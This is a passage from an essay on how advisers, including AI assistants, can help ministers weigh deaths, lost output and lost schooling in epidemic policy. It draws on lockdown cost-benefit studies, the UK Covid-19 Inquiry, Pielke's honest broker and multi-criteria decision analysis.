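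The HSE figure includes £570,000 of financial costs, partly for lost production, which the table already counts. Without that £570,000, the figure is still £1.69m and B is still the best option. The result at £0.7m is much less secure. D becomes cheaper than B if a lost school day costs more than £160, rather than the assumed £100, or if the average person who dies would otherwise have had fewer than nine years of good health left, rather than the assumed ten.

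The official figures also have different purposes. The NICE range is a limit on what the health service will pay for a treatment out of a budget that the government sets. The limit can rise to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases. The £70,000 figure is an estimate of what people think a year of good health is worth, whoever pays. For an epidemic policy whose costs fall mostly on shops, workers and pupils, £70,000 therefore seems a better choice than £30,000. The argument isn't conclusive, because a government that spends billions on closures will have less to spend on hospitals later.

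Another difficulty is that HM Treasury doesn't intend its values for life and health to be used in emergencies or rescues. It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the values are based on what people would pay to avoid very small risks. Under D the average inhabitant's risk of dying is one in a thousand, which is perhaps small enough, but the risk to an 85-year-old in a respiratory epidemic may be many times higher. An adviser who prices the table with these values should at least tell the minister that they aren't intended for this use.

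### Why studies of lockdowns disagreed

Within weeks of the first lockdowns, economists began to publish studies of their costs and benefits, and their conclusions differed as widely as those of the four advisers. *Does Social Distancing Matter?* (Greenstone and Nigam, 2020) used the Imperial College model to estimate that three or four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million lives in the United States. It put the benefit at about $8 trillion, using official US values for a life, adjusted for age, but did not estimate the costs.

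In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve for COVID-19*, Thunström and colleagues (2020) estimated that distancing would save 1.24 million American lives, valued at $10m each, and cost about $7.2 trillion in extra lost output, for a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. In *Living with COVID-19*, Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020) concluded that the British lockdown of March to June 2020 cost more than it was worth. They valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £30,000. In the case most favourable to the lockdown, it saved 440,000 people who would each have had ten more QALYs, a benefit of £132bn, while the lowest estimate of lost output was £200bn.

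Most of the difference between the two results comes from the monetary value each team places on a life. On Thunström and colleagues' estimates, distancing is worthwhile if a life is worth more than about $5.8m. On Miles and colleagues' estimates most favourable to lockdown, it is worthwhile if a life is worth more than about £0.45m. If each team had used the other's value, both would have reversed their conclusions (at least in that favourable case), even with the same estimates of deaths and output.

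Miles and colleagues also considered the other end of their range, where the lockdown saved only 20,000 lives because most of the people at risk would have protected themselves anyway or died anyway. At the same cost of £200bn, a life would have to be worth £10m for the lockdown to break even. The break-even price therefore varies 22-fold, from £0.45m to £10m, depending on how many lives the lockdown saved. The official prices in the table above differ by a factor of about 33. In this case at least, disagreements over values and over facts were about equally large, and either was enough to change the answer.

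| Benefit of the British lockdown, to set against a cost of at least £200bn | 20,000 lives saved | 440,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| £0.3m per life | £6bn | £132bn |
| £2.26m per life | £45bn | £996bn |

If a life is valued at £0.3m, the lockdown's costs exceed its benefits on every estimate in the range, so further research on infections would not have changed the result. At £2.26m, the benefits exceed the costs if the lockdown saved more than about 88,000 people, so the result depends heavily on how many lives it saved.

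The price put on a life also depends on how analysts treat age, which matters here because most people who died of COVID-19 were old. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2021), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, compared three ways to account for age in the United States. If every death counts equally, the average value of preventing one is $10.63m. If the value rises until middle age and then falls, as some studies of workers' pay suggest, it is $8.31m. If every remaining year of life has the same value, it is $4.47m. The first two figures are above Thunström and colleagues' break-even price of $5.8m and the last is below it, so the choice among these three defensible methods can decide whether distancing was worth its cost.

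Economists haven't settled the matter since. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has spent decades estimating these values, told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. In February 2026 the commission was still discussing such objections in a Federal Register notice (2026).

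Wellbeing-years can avoid some of these problems. In *When to Release the Lockdown*, Layard and colleagues (2020) used them to compare dates for ending the British lockdown. They weighed the effects of an earlier release on incomes, jobs and mental health against the additional deaths. Their provisional figures put the best release date at about the beginning of June. Asking when to end the lockdown was more useful than asking whether it was worthwhile as a whole, because in May 2020 ministers could still choose the date.

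Heatley (2020), an economist at New Zealand's Productivity Commission, also looked at the next decision instead of the whole policy. Heatley estimated that the government's decision to keep the country's strictest restrictions for five extra days in April 2020 had a net cost of NZ$741m compared with moving to the next level down on time. New Zealand may still have been right to lock down in the first place. The last few days of a closure cost about as much as the first few, but by then there may be few infections left to prevent. An adviser who compares only A and D, and never a shorter A, can miss that the last few days may not be worth their cost.

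### What people would have done without orders

To estimate a lockdown's costs and benefits, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which economists call the *counterfactual*. The UK Treasury told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it could not make this comparison.

The simplest way to estimate the effects of stay-at-home orders is to compare them with an epidemic in which people carry on as normal. This exaggerates both the lives saved and the economic cost, because frightened people stay at home and avoid restaurants without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared US businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by about 60%, but legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. An adviser who corrects for this only when estimating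 deaths, or only when estimating output, will bias the result.

Bognanni, Hanley and colleagues (2026), in *Economics and Epidemics*, corrected both sides with a model in which people decide whether to go out. Each trip has some value to the person making it and a risk of infection that rises with the number of infectious people around. People make the trip if its value is greater than the risk multiplied by the harm that catching the disease would do them. They therefore cancel their less important trips when infections rise and go out again when infections fall.

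The team fitted this model to daily data up to late May 2020 from about 1,000 US counties, which held more than 80% of the country's population. The data covered cases, deaths, hours worked and people's movements, which the team tracked using phone locations. County data helped to separate voluntary caution from compliance with orders, because many counties issued orders before their states did.

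They then simulated what would have happened if every restriction had ended on 1 August 2020. Business recovers at first, but then infections rise and people cut back their activity. About 620,000 people die in the following year, while output stays more than 10% below its level before the pandemic. Without a vaccine, the epidemic continues for several more years and about 1.25 million people die in all. An adviser would be badly wrong to assume that ending the restrictions would restore the economy, or to blame the restrictions for all of the lost output.

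Whether lockdowns are worthwhile in the model depends mainly on what comes afterwards:

- With no vaccine and no prospect of eliminating the virus, the best policy is close to having no orders at all. Infections stop spreading only when about 71% of people have had the disease, and a lockdown can delay that but not prevent it.
- With a vaccine a year away, the best policy is two to four months of restrictions about as strict as stay-at-home orders, then about eight months of milder ones. A delay can now save lives, because people who avoid infection until the vaccine arrives may never catch the disease.
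- If a country can eliminate the virus, or reduce it until testing and tracing can control it, a strict lockdown of about two months is best. Over a year, this leads to both fewer deaths and more output.

The best policy was much the same whether a vaccine was six months, one year or two years away, so an adviser in 2020 would have needed only a rough forecast of when one would arrive. Vaccination began that December. The study therefore gives some support to the restrictions of late 2020, but Bognanni and colleagues assumed that people who recovered were permanently immune, and their data ended before the summer of 2020. They also found that masks made trips safer, which both reduced infections and increased economic activity.

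The study also shows a less visible way of choosing weights. The team inferred the cost of an infection from how much activity people gave up to avoid one, rather than using an official value of life. They note that a planner who valued life differently might choose a different policy. Their measure of welfare is total output minus the cost of all infections. Lost schooling is therefore an objective outside the model, even though economists built the model to weigh costs and benefits and closing schools is one of the policies in the data.

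People in Britain still disagree about how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Hallett's report for the Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University Business School, attacked this figure in UnHerd (2025). He cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and work by the statistician Simon Wood indicating that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns.

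The two percentages could both be correct, because one is an average over many countries and dates, while the other concerns a single week in which, on the Inquiry's account, infections were multiplying fast. But if Wood is right about the timing, voluntary caution and earlier, milder measures had already reversed the growth in infections, and the Inquiry's estimate is much too high. Paton overstates the evidence when he writes that the overwhelming conclusion of cost-benefit studies is that the costs dwarf any plausible benefits, since Thunström and colleagues found a large net benefit. His complaint that the Inquiry never weighed the harm of lockdowns against the lives saved is better supported.

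### Hidden weights and hidden losers

The main objection to the second view is that a total hides the judgements behind it. A minister who reads that B has a net advantage of £9.8bn over D may mistake this for a finding about the epidemic. The minister can't tell from the total that the adviser valued a death at £2.26m and a school day at £100, or that D would have come out ahead under a different official figure.

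A total also doesn't show who loses. Adding up gains and losses treats £1 as worth the same to everyone, and a positive result means only that the winners could compensate the losers, which they may never do. In an epidemic, distancing often benefits some people and harms others. Greenstone and Nigam found that about 90% of the benefit of distancing went to Americans aged 50 or over. Pupils lose schooling, and much of the lost income falls on people who can't work from home.

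Defenders of the method reply that it already includes remedies for both problems. One is to publish the *switching value*, the value of an assumption at which the recommendation would change. The £0.625m and £4.25m in the worked example are switching values, and a minister who sees them knows that B is the best option only for someone whose value for a death lies between them. HM Treasury requires officials to calculate switching values for the preferred option.

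The same technique works for effects that nobody has priced, such as the loss of liberty in the worked example. At £2.26m per death, B's advantage over D is about £9.8bn, or £980 per inhabitant, so D is better only if the additional restrictions under B are worse than a loss of £980 per person. At £13,000 per wellbeing-year, that corresponds to a fall of about half a point in everyone's life satisfaction for the eight weeks. A minister can form a view on whether partial closure would make people that much unhappier, which is much easier than putting a price on liberty directly.

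When losses are unequal, analysts can apply *distributional weights*, which count £1 for more when a poorer household gains or loses it. The Treasury's formula divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power of 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median about 0.4. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the lost output in the worked example fell on households with half the median income. B would then be better than D only if preventing a death was worth more than about £1.36m, instead of £0.625m. D would now be better at the health department's £70,000 per QALY, but B would still be better at the HSE figure. Officials who use these weights must show the result with and without them.

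These remedies answer much of the objection, provided that the analyst uses them and the decider reads them. But the Treasury's formula adjusts for income and doesn't address whether the young should give up schooling to protect the old. The power of 1.3 is an average from studies of how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people, and a minister may have other reasons to favour the poor. A more awkward problem is that the remedies take time to read, and part of the case for the second view was that deciders have too little time. A minister with ten minutes will probably read the recommendation and skip the sensitivity tables.

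HM Treasury doesn't trust totals on their own either. It tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold. They must also consider risks, the distribution of gains and losses, and effects they could not price. In official practice, then, the calculation gives a first ranking, and decision makers balance it against these other considerations.

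### Whether an AI adviser can supply the missing values

A sufficiently capable AI system can read every study of lockdowns, run thousands of variations on a model and do in a minute what the Treasury did not manage in a year. This would improve the estimates. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) makes an argument about whether it would also help with the values.

Villiger starts from the standard theory of rational choice. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. They choose the option with the highest total. An AI system can help at nearly every step, for example by finding options the person had missed or improving the probability estimates. It can also help people work out what they value, as a conversation with a friend might. In what Villiger calls an easy choice, where a person's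 values determine how the options rank, this help makes the decision faster and more accurate.

Some choices remain hard even with better information. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger describes options that are "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they offer such different things. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. The person can resolve it by committing to one of the values at stake, such as taking responsibility for other people's health. An AI system can suggest reasons for doing so, but they count only if the person recognises and adopts them. If the person simply does what the system suggests, the system has done no more than a coin toss would.

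Villiger also considers choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child. People can't know beforehand what parenthood will be worth to them, and it may change what they value. An AI system could predict how similar people felt about it, but could not settle how much weight to give a person's present values against their future ones, because that is itself a question of value. Villiger concludes that AI assistance can't determine the rational choice if the values of the options don't already do so. The argument assumes an ideal system, free of bias and correct about everything in its data, so better models would not undermine it.

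The argument is about individuals and applies only partly to governments. One of Villiger's objections is that a prediction from other people's experience gives a person the values of a group instead of their own. A government might reasonably want the group's values. If ministers have decided to follow the average citizen's willingness to pay for safety, an AI system could estimate it better than a survey does, and the choice between A, B and D would be easy. But ministers first have to decide to follow that average, rather than counting every year of life equally or giving priority to children. Villiger's conclusion does seem to hold for this earlier decision, because more data about what people would pay cannot establish that willingness to pay is the right standard.

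An AI adviser that follows the second view risks treating a hard choice as an easy one. Villiger points out that a system that learns from behaviour can't distinguish someone who prefers an option from someone who has only committed to it, and so may report a preference where there was a decision to make. Official prices create a similar risk. To choose between A, B and D, an assistant needs some value for a death. If it was trained on more American analysis than British, it might use the American value and recommend strict closure to a British official, who would have no reason to suspect that the advice depended on a figure from the US Department of Transportation.

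An assistant can reduce this risk and still make a recommendation by adding one sentence, which a minister with ten minutes has time to read. It could tell the official that B is best if preventing a death is worth between about £0.6m and £4.25m, that Britain's workplace-safety regulator uses £2.26m, and that the range depends on an assumed value of £100 for each lost day of school.

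## The third view: set out the options and trade-offs without a verdict

On the third view, the adviser should not recommend any option. This goes only slightly further than recommending B while telling the minister how much a death must count for B to be the best option. The adviser still estimates how each option would affect deaths, output and schooling, even if the minister didn't ask about all three, but the minister weighs those effects and chooses.

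Setting out the options should avoid the narrow advice of the first view and the hidden weights of the second, as long as the adviser lists the right options and the minister can use the list.

### Pielke's four roles

The best-known version of this view comes from Roger Pielke, an American political scientist. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes four roles that scientists can take towards policymakers. In an epidemic, a *pure scientist* would publish research on how the infection spreads and have no contact with the minister. A *science arbiter* would answer the minister's factual questions, such as how many infections happen in schools. An *issue advocate* would try to narrow the minister's choice, often to one option, for instance by urging the minister to close the schools. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* would explain what the government could do and what would follow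 from each choice, and might add options that the minister hadn't considered. In a later series of posts, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists what people could do without recommending a choice.

An expert's right role depends on whether people agree about values and how certain the facts are. Pielke contrasts a tornado with abortion policy. Everyone in the path of a tornado wants to survive, so an expert who can tell them where it will strike has more or less told them what to do. People who disagree about abortion law disagree mainly about values, and better data will not resolve their disagreement. An expert who calls one abortion policy correct has added a personal judgement to the science. The choice between A, B and D is like abortion policy because the experts agree on every estimate, and ministers with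 different values would prefer different options.

Pielke calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy, and he thinks honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocacy groups together already cover the options. He mainly objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for one policy while claiming only to report the science. He worries that if enough scientists do this, people will come to treat science as just another form of politics. Advocates are also usually easy to find, but few institutions have the job of setting out alternatives.

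### Mapping whole pathways

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, works under a similar rule. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, ask how a panel can follow this rule. Ottmar Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, so the paper partly describes his own practice.

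Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that people can't tell whether a goal is worth pursuing until they know what reaching it involves. They therefore reject the common view that politicians should set the goal and scientists should find the best way to reach it. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and uses a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. These lead farmers to grow a lot of crops for fuel. Clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases, which undoes some of the benefit, and food prices may rise. The policy also has other benefits, such as cleaner air and more secure energy supplies. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2°C limit.

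Food security here is an outside objective that nobody noticed until someone traced the policy's effects. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want researchers to map several *policy pathways*, each of which combines a goal, the measures for reaching it and their likely consequences. Researchers first define the problem with the people it affects, and include rival definitions if people disagree. They then trace the effects of each set of measures, including effects on goals from other fields, and publish the results with their assumptions and value judgements. The public debates the pathways and politicians choose. Later, researchers check what happened and use their findings as the starting point for the next assessment.

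The main difference from Pielke's honest broker is that the goal itself stays open to revision. Mapping several pathways also makes it harder for politicians to claim that science left them no choice, as British ministers did when they said they were "following the science".

The table in the worked example stops after eight weeks, and a pathway would show what could follow. Strict closure followed by a vaccine is a very different policy from strict closure followed by a second wave, although both begin with row A. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch call this kind of mapping arduous and say it needs further testing. They had in mind assessments like the IPCC's, which take years, while a minister in an epidemic may have only days.

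### Scotland's four harms

The Scottish Government tried something similar under that kind of pressure. On 23 April 2020, a month into the first lockdown, it published a framework that listed four harms: direct harm from COVID-19, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. It said it would have to balance them "so as to minimise overall harm".

Officials and advisers filled in the framework. *COVID-19 Framework for Decision Making* (December 2020), a Scottish Government report, explains how the government rated activities and restrictions. For direct harm, officials considered how an activity might spread the virus, such as whether people met indoors, how many took part and how long they stayed. For other harm to health, they considered deaths from other causes and changes to health and care services. For harm to society, they used health, justice, education and polling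 data to assess matters such as learning, loneliness and trust in government. Some effects, such as those on mental health, could fall under two headings, and officials tried not to count them twice.

The Scottish Cabinet began referring to the four harms on 28 April. A formal Four Harms Group wasn't set up until October, but John Swinney, then deputy first minister, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that advisers had been assembling the material since April. Cabinet papers came from across the government, and the chief medical officer attended Cabinet to advise on them. Caroline Lamb, the director-general for health and social care, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the papers could present both a consensus and a range of options. Lesley Fraser, another senior official, said at the Inquiry's hearing on 19 January 2024 that the framework let Parliament and the public see how ministers meant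 to balance the harms and hold ministers to account.

Ministers did not give the four harms equal weight. According to Cabinet minutes from October 2020, "limiting the spread of the virus should always be the first priority". Kate Forbes, the finance secretary, said that the other harms would end sooner if the government suppressed infections. In the terms of the worked example, this amounts to a claim that strict suppression dominates the alternatives over a long enough period. If that is true, ministers have no trade-off to weigh. But the claim is a factual one, and whether it holds depends on the circumstances. The model by Bognanni and colleagues supports it if a country can eliminate the virus, but not if elimination is impossible and no vaccine is coming.

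Hallett found that this assumption discouraged ministers from looking for measures with a better balance across all four harms. She thought the framework was a helpful basis for evaluating restrictions, but said the analysis of the other harms could have been more sophisticated. Forbes accepted that better systems could have reduced the economic harm. She said the government had often paid people to offset the harm of restrictions when it could have avoided some of that harm, for instance by investing earlier in technology for contact tracing and schools.

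Forbes's example suggests a weakness in how Scotland applied the third view. Officials listed the harms carefully, but listing them doesn't produce new options. If every option under discussion puts suppression first, information about schooling and jobs can affect only the details.

### The dispute over SAGE's minutes

SAGE's official output was its minutes, which gave ministers a single agreed account of the science. This practice followed Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response, which recommended that governments receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was.

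Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SAGE's modelling sub-group, told the Inquiry that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus. He said that expressing only one view gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options" and steers them towards a particular course. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, conceded a "potential weakness" but said ministers had other ways to learn what scientists thought. He and Patrick Vallance briefed the prime minister in person and tried to convey the range of opinion around SAGE's central view. Officials from government departments could also observe the full debate. Hallett notes that the briefings helped only people who attended them or saw a record, and that it is unclear whether the observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

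Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made a stronger case for consensus. He said that if advisers gave a prime minister several scientific opinions, the prime minister would ask them which to believe. The decision would then depend on one person's judgement instead of a view that many experts had discussed and tested.

Van-Tam is probably right about estimates, because a prime minister is in no position to judge between two models of transmission. But choosing between policies is the prime minister's job, and Woolhouse's complaint doesn't separate this from judging estimates. Scientists can agree on one set of estimates, with a range for uncertainty, and still set out several policies, as the experts in the worked example do. Whitty's reply explains how ministers could learn about scientific disagreement, but not whether they saw enough options.

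Hallett's conclusion fits this distinction. She judged the consensus method effective on balance and thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long in an emergency. But she wants future minutes to give levels of confidence and explain the main uncertainties. She also wants the advisory body to provide a "menu of options", from which ministers would still choose.

### What an assistant would say

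Given the table from the worked example, an AI assistant that followed the third view might answer the minister like this:

> You can probably drop C, because B has fewer deaths, less lost output and fewer lost school days. Of the other three options, A has the fewest deaths, at 2,000, but loses £4bn more output and 30 more school days per pupil than B. B keeps schools mostly open. It leads to 2,000 more deaths than A, and loses £3bn more output and five more school days per pupil than D. D loses the least output and schooling, but 6,000 more people die than under B. The table doesn't cover liberty, which A restricts most and D least. The choice depends on how much you think each of these losses matters.

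The minister could read this in under a minute. It doesn't put a price on a death or give a total. The assistant has still made choices, such as putting deaths first, and its own values may have influenced them.

Pielke doubts that one person can do this job well on a contested issue. Everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, so he would give the work to committees that are well connected to policymakers. A general AI assistant has roughly a committee's range of knowledge, but it doesn't have members who will argue with one another.

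### What a list leaves out and what it buries

An adviser can't list every option and every effect, and the decider may not realise that some are missing. Both kinds of omission happened in 2020. John Edmunds, another member of SAGE's modelling sub-group, told the Inquiry that in early March he wasn't sure a lockdown was politically acceptable. The group therefore spent less time modelling lockdowns than it should have. Later that month, a group of senior UK ministers decided to discuss only the data on a new COVID-19 dashboard. Hallett found that they sometimes overlooked harms the dashboard didn't cover, such as the effect of missed schooling on children and a rise in domestic abuse.

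Supporters of the third view admit that whoever sets out the options has power over the decision. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) proposes a similar role for AI assistants in augmented-reality headsets. A hospital doctor, for instance, would see the possible treatments in a branching diagram that shows the uncertainty of each and labels the judgements that came from the AI. Piumsomboon concedes that "choosing what to make legible is itself a normative act", and asks only that users be able to inspect and change that choice.

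The usual reply is that a bare recommendation leaves out even more. An adviser can also let the people affected help choose the options, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest, or at least mention the most important omissions. The assistant above could add that it hadn't considered a closure shorter than eight weeks, and offer to do so. No form of advice, including this one, helps with effects that nobody has thought of.

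Making the list longer is a less satisfactory remedy because a long list can bury what matters. A government that can switch five measures on or off has 32 possible packages. Removing dominated options shortens the list, but this works less well as the adviser adds criteria, since each option then has more chances to be best at something. If 20 options have scores that are unrelated to one another, about seven remain on average after this check with three criteria, and about 16 with six. Scores in a real epidemic are related, so the numbers would differ, but an adviser who considers more outside objectives can usually discard fewer options.

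The adviser therefore has to select which options to show. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend presenting pathways that reflect the goals and values people dispute. In the worked example, the adviser would show A, B and D and leave out a dozen minor variants of B, which the minister could ask for later. This is sensible, but it requires the adviser to judge which differences matter, and that is one of the judgments the third view is meant to leave to the minister. Researchers have also tested whether people choose better from a list or with a recommendation, and those trials are relevant to how much selection is worthwhile.

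### When one option is plainly better

A more serious objection is that an adviser who withholds a verdict may be avoiding responsibility. Suppose an option E reduces output by as much as B and loses nine school days per pupil instead of ten, but leads to 9,000 deaths instead of 4,000. None of the other options dominates E, because E loses fewer school days than B and leads to fewer deaths than D. An adviser who applied the third view mechanically would list E alongside the others, as though a sensible minister might choose it.

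The adviser can partly answer this objection by stating the trade-off directly, because an honest table will often make it clear when one option is plainly better. E is better than B only for someone who thinks that one day of school for each pupil is worth more than 5,000 lives. At the value of £100 per pupil per day used earlier, that means valuing a life at less than £30,000, and few ministers would need a recommendation after reading that.

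Pielke's argument for setting out alternatives applies where people's values conflict, but nearly everyone's values count against E. An adviser who says so is relying on values that almost everyone shares, much like the expert in Pielke's tornado example who tells people to take shelter. The third view can therefore allow verdicts in easy cases. However, an adviser with strong opinions may see easy cases everywhere. Ferguson and colleagues called suppression "the only viable strategy", and they probably thought the choice was an easy case.

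The reply also works less well when someone asks the adviser for a recommendation. The head of a small school, with an hour to decide whether to close, may read three balanced paragraphs and ask which option the assistant would choose. If the assistant does favour one, refusing to say so hides something the head would want to know, and its preference may already have affected the list. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, defends the political scientist Charles Lindblom's alternative to the honest broker. Lindblom thought that all analysis serves some interests and values more than others, and he wanted analysts to acknowledge this while helping people solve problems together. An assistant could do something similar, with a small concession to the second view, by giving the options first and then, if asked, its own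 preference and the value judgement behind it.

### Training models to present several positions

AI researchers use the term *Overton pluralism* for answers that present several reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from two other aims. A model with *steerable pluralism* answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer about as often as people in some reference group do.

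These aims would lead to different advice. Suppose 60% of citizens prefer B, 30% prefer A and 10% prefer D. A minister who asked a distributional model once would have a 30% chance of being told A, and might never learn that most citizens disagreed. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions every time, though it need not give the share of citizens who hold each one.

Varied answers are not enough, because some of the variety may come from the model's uncertainty rather than from real disagreement among people. An assistant that recommended A, B, C and D equally often would look more open-minded than one that never recommended C, but nobody who understood the table would support C. Someone therefore has to find out which positions people hold and can defend.

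*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against the objection that a full list must be long. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to train fairly small models to cover a range of perspectives. These models scored higher than larger ones that were only instructed to do so, and higher than a system that combined several models, each trained on texts from a different community. With no limit on length, the trained models covered more perspectives than the untrained ones in substantially shorter answers. However, the scores don't measure the decisions that readers make with these answers.

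An assistant can also cover people's positions without explaining the options. It could tell the minister that some people put saving lives first while others worry more about schooling and freedom. This answer would be balanced and short, but the minister would not learn what moving from A to B gains and loses. The range of positions that people accept can also change within days. An assistant that offered only the policies Britons were seriously discussing in early March 2020 might have given little space to a national lockdown, which the government ordered on 23 March.

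## The fourth view: apply the weights of the person who decides

A minister who has read a fair account of A, B and D still has to weigh deaths, lost output and lost schooling against one another. On the fourth view, the adviser helps with this too, by asking the minister how much each effect matters and calculating which option is best by those weights. The minister receives a recommendation, as on the second view, but it is based on the minister's own priorities rather than a price that the adviser chose.

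Supporters of this view like how it divides the work between advisers, who supply the facts and arithmetic, and ministers, who supply the priorities. Written weights also make the value judgement easy to find, so if a minister has given deaths a weight of 0.60, Parliament can ask why.

Weights are also practical when there are many options. A minister can compare three options without them, but would struggle to compare the 32 packages that a government can make from five measures. An adviser who knows the minister's weights can rank all 32 by the same priorities.

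The usual method is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). The American decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out much of its theory in a 1976 book, and British officials use a simplified form of it.

### From scores to a recommendation

The minister and the adviser first agree on the criteria, which should cover every difference between the options that matters to the minister. In the worked example, the criteria are the three columns of the table. The adviser then converts each column into scores from 0 to 100, giving 100 to the best option and 0 to the worst. For deaths, A scores 100 with 2,000 and D scores 0 with 10,000. B avoids 6,000 of the 8,000 additional deaths under D, so it scores 75.

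| Option | Deaths (weight 0.60) | Output (weight 0.25) | School days (weight 0.15) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict closure | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B: partial closure, schools mostly open | 75 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| C: partial closure, schools shut | 69 | 43 | 0 | 52 |
| D: voluntary measures | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

With these scores, every lost school day counts as equally harmful. A minister may instead think that the first ten days do little harm and the last ten do a lot. The Government Analysis Function recommends finding out by asking for halfway points. The adviser would ask the minister how many lost days would do an amount of harm halfway between the harm from 5 days and the harm from 40, then draw a curve through this and similar answers.

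The weights come from a procedure called *swing weighting*. The adviser asks the minister to imagine a policy with the worst value in every column of the table: 10,000 deaths, £9bn of lost output and 40 lost school days. The adviser then asks which one column the minister would improve to its best level, and the minister chooses deaths. That swing, from 10,000 deaths to 2,000, gets a rating of 100. The minister rates the other swings against it, giving 42 to cutting lost output from £9bn to £2bn and 25 to cutting lost school days from 40 to 5. Dividing each rating by their sum, 167, gives weights of 0.60 for deaths, 0.25 for lost output and 0.15 for lost school days.

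The adviser multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. For B, this is 0.60 × 75 + 0.25 × 57 + 0.15 × 86, or about 72, the highest total. Only the differences between totals mean anything. A score of 0 stands for the worst option in the table, not a complete absence of benefit, so B is not 1.8 times as good as D even though its total is 1.8 times as high.

The last step is a sensitivity test, in which the adviser changes the weights to see whether the recommendation changes. If output and schooling keep their ratio of five to three, B is the best option whenever the weight on deaths is between about 0.30 and 0.73. A health minister who wants a weight of 0.70 and a finance minister who wants 0.35 should therefore both choose B, even though they disagree strongly about values. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British guide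 for officials, illustrates a closer case, in which one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and reducing two others puts the second option ahead by half a point.

The minister's weights also imply that one death is equivalent to £2.1m of lost output, and one pupil's lost school day to about £80. As a check, the adviser can read these figures back to the minister, who may want to change an answer on hearing them.

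Adding up weighted scores makes sense only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on a third. A minister might say that losing another £1bn of output would be worse if schools were shut as well, because parents would have to find childcare on smaller incomes. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to treat "it depends" as a warning, and usually to redefine the criteria. The guide for officials sets a stricter test, that performance on one criterion should not directly affect performance on another. The criteria in an epidemic could hardly meet it, since illness itself keeps people from work. But the scores can be added without meeting this stricter test, as long as the minister cares about each criterion for its own sake.

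The British government lets officials use MCDA to cut a long list of public spending options to a short one, but they must then compare the shortlist by cost-benefit analysis or by cost per unit of effect. The Government Analysis Function also keeps anything already measured in money out of the scores. Under that rule, the adviser would combine only deaths and schooling, and show the minister the lost output separately. This avoids counting money twice, but leaves the minister without help on the hardest comparison, which is between lost output and the other two.

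### When a losing option drops out

Suppose Parliament rules out voluntary measures, which removes D. D had the lowest total, and losing it shouldn't affect the choice among the others. The adviser rescales the scores so that the worst remaining option in each column gets 0 and the best gets 100, then applies the weights the minister has already given.

| Option | Deaths | Output | School days | Total with the old weights | Total with new weights |
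|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 41 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 67 |
| C | 0 | 75 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

With the old weights, the recommendation changes from B to A, although A, B and the minister's values are the same as before. The weight on deaths is now too high. The minister gave 0.60 to a swing of 8,000 deaths, but the worst remaining option, C, leads to only 2,500 more deaths than A. Applying 0.60 to this smaller swing makes each death equivalent to £3.8m of lost output, instead of the £2.1m the minister intended.

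The adviser can correct this by asking the minister for the weights again. A minister whose values are unchanged will now give the smaller swing in deaths a lower rating, and the weights become about 0.41 for deaths, 0.31 for output and 0.28 for schooling. B then wins by 67 to 41. Alternatively, the adviser can set the scales at the start to cover any policy the government might consider, say from 0 to 12,000 deaths. The Government Analysis Function calls this a global scale, on which removing an option doesn't change any scores.

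An AI assistant could easily make this mistake by storing that a user puts 60% of the weight on safety and applying that figure to the next decision, where the options are different. It would do better to store the trade-off itself, such as £2.1m of output for one death, which doesn't depend on the options available.

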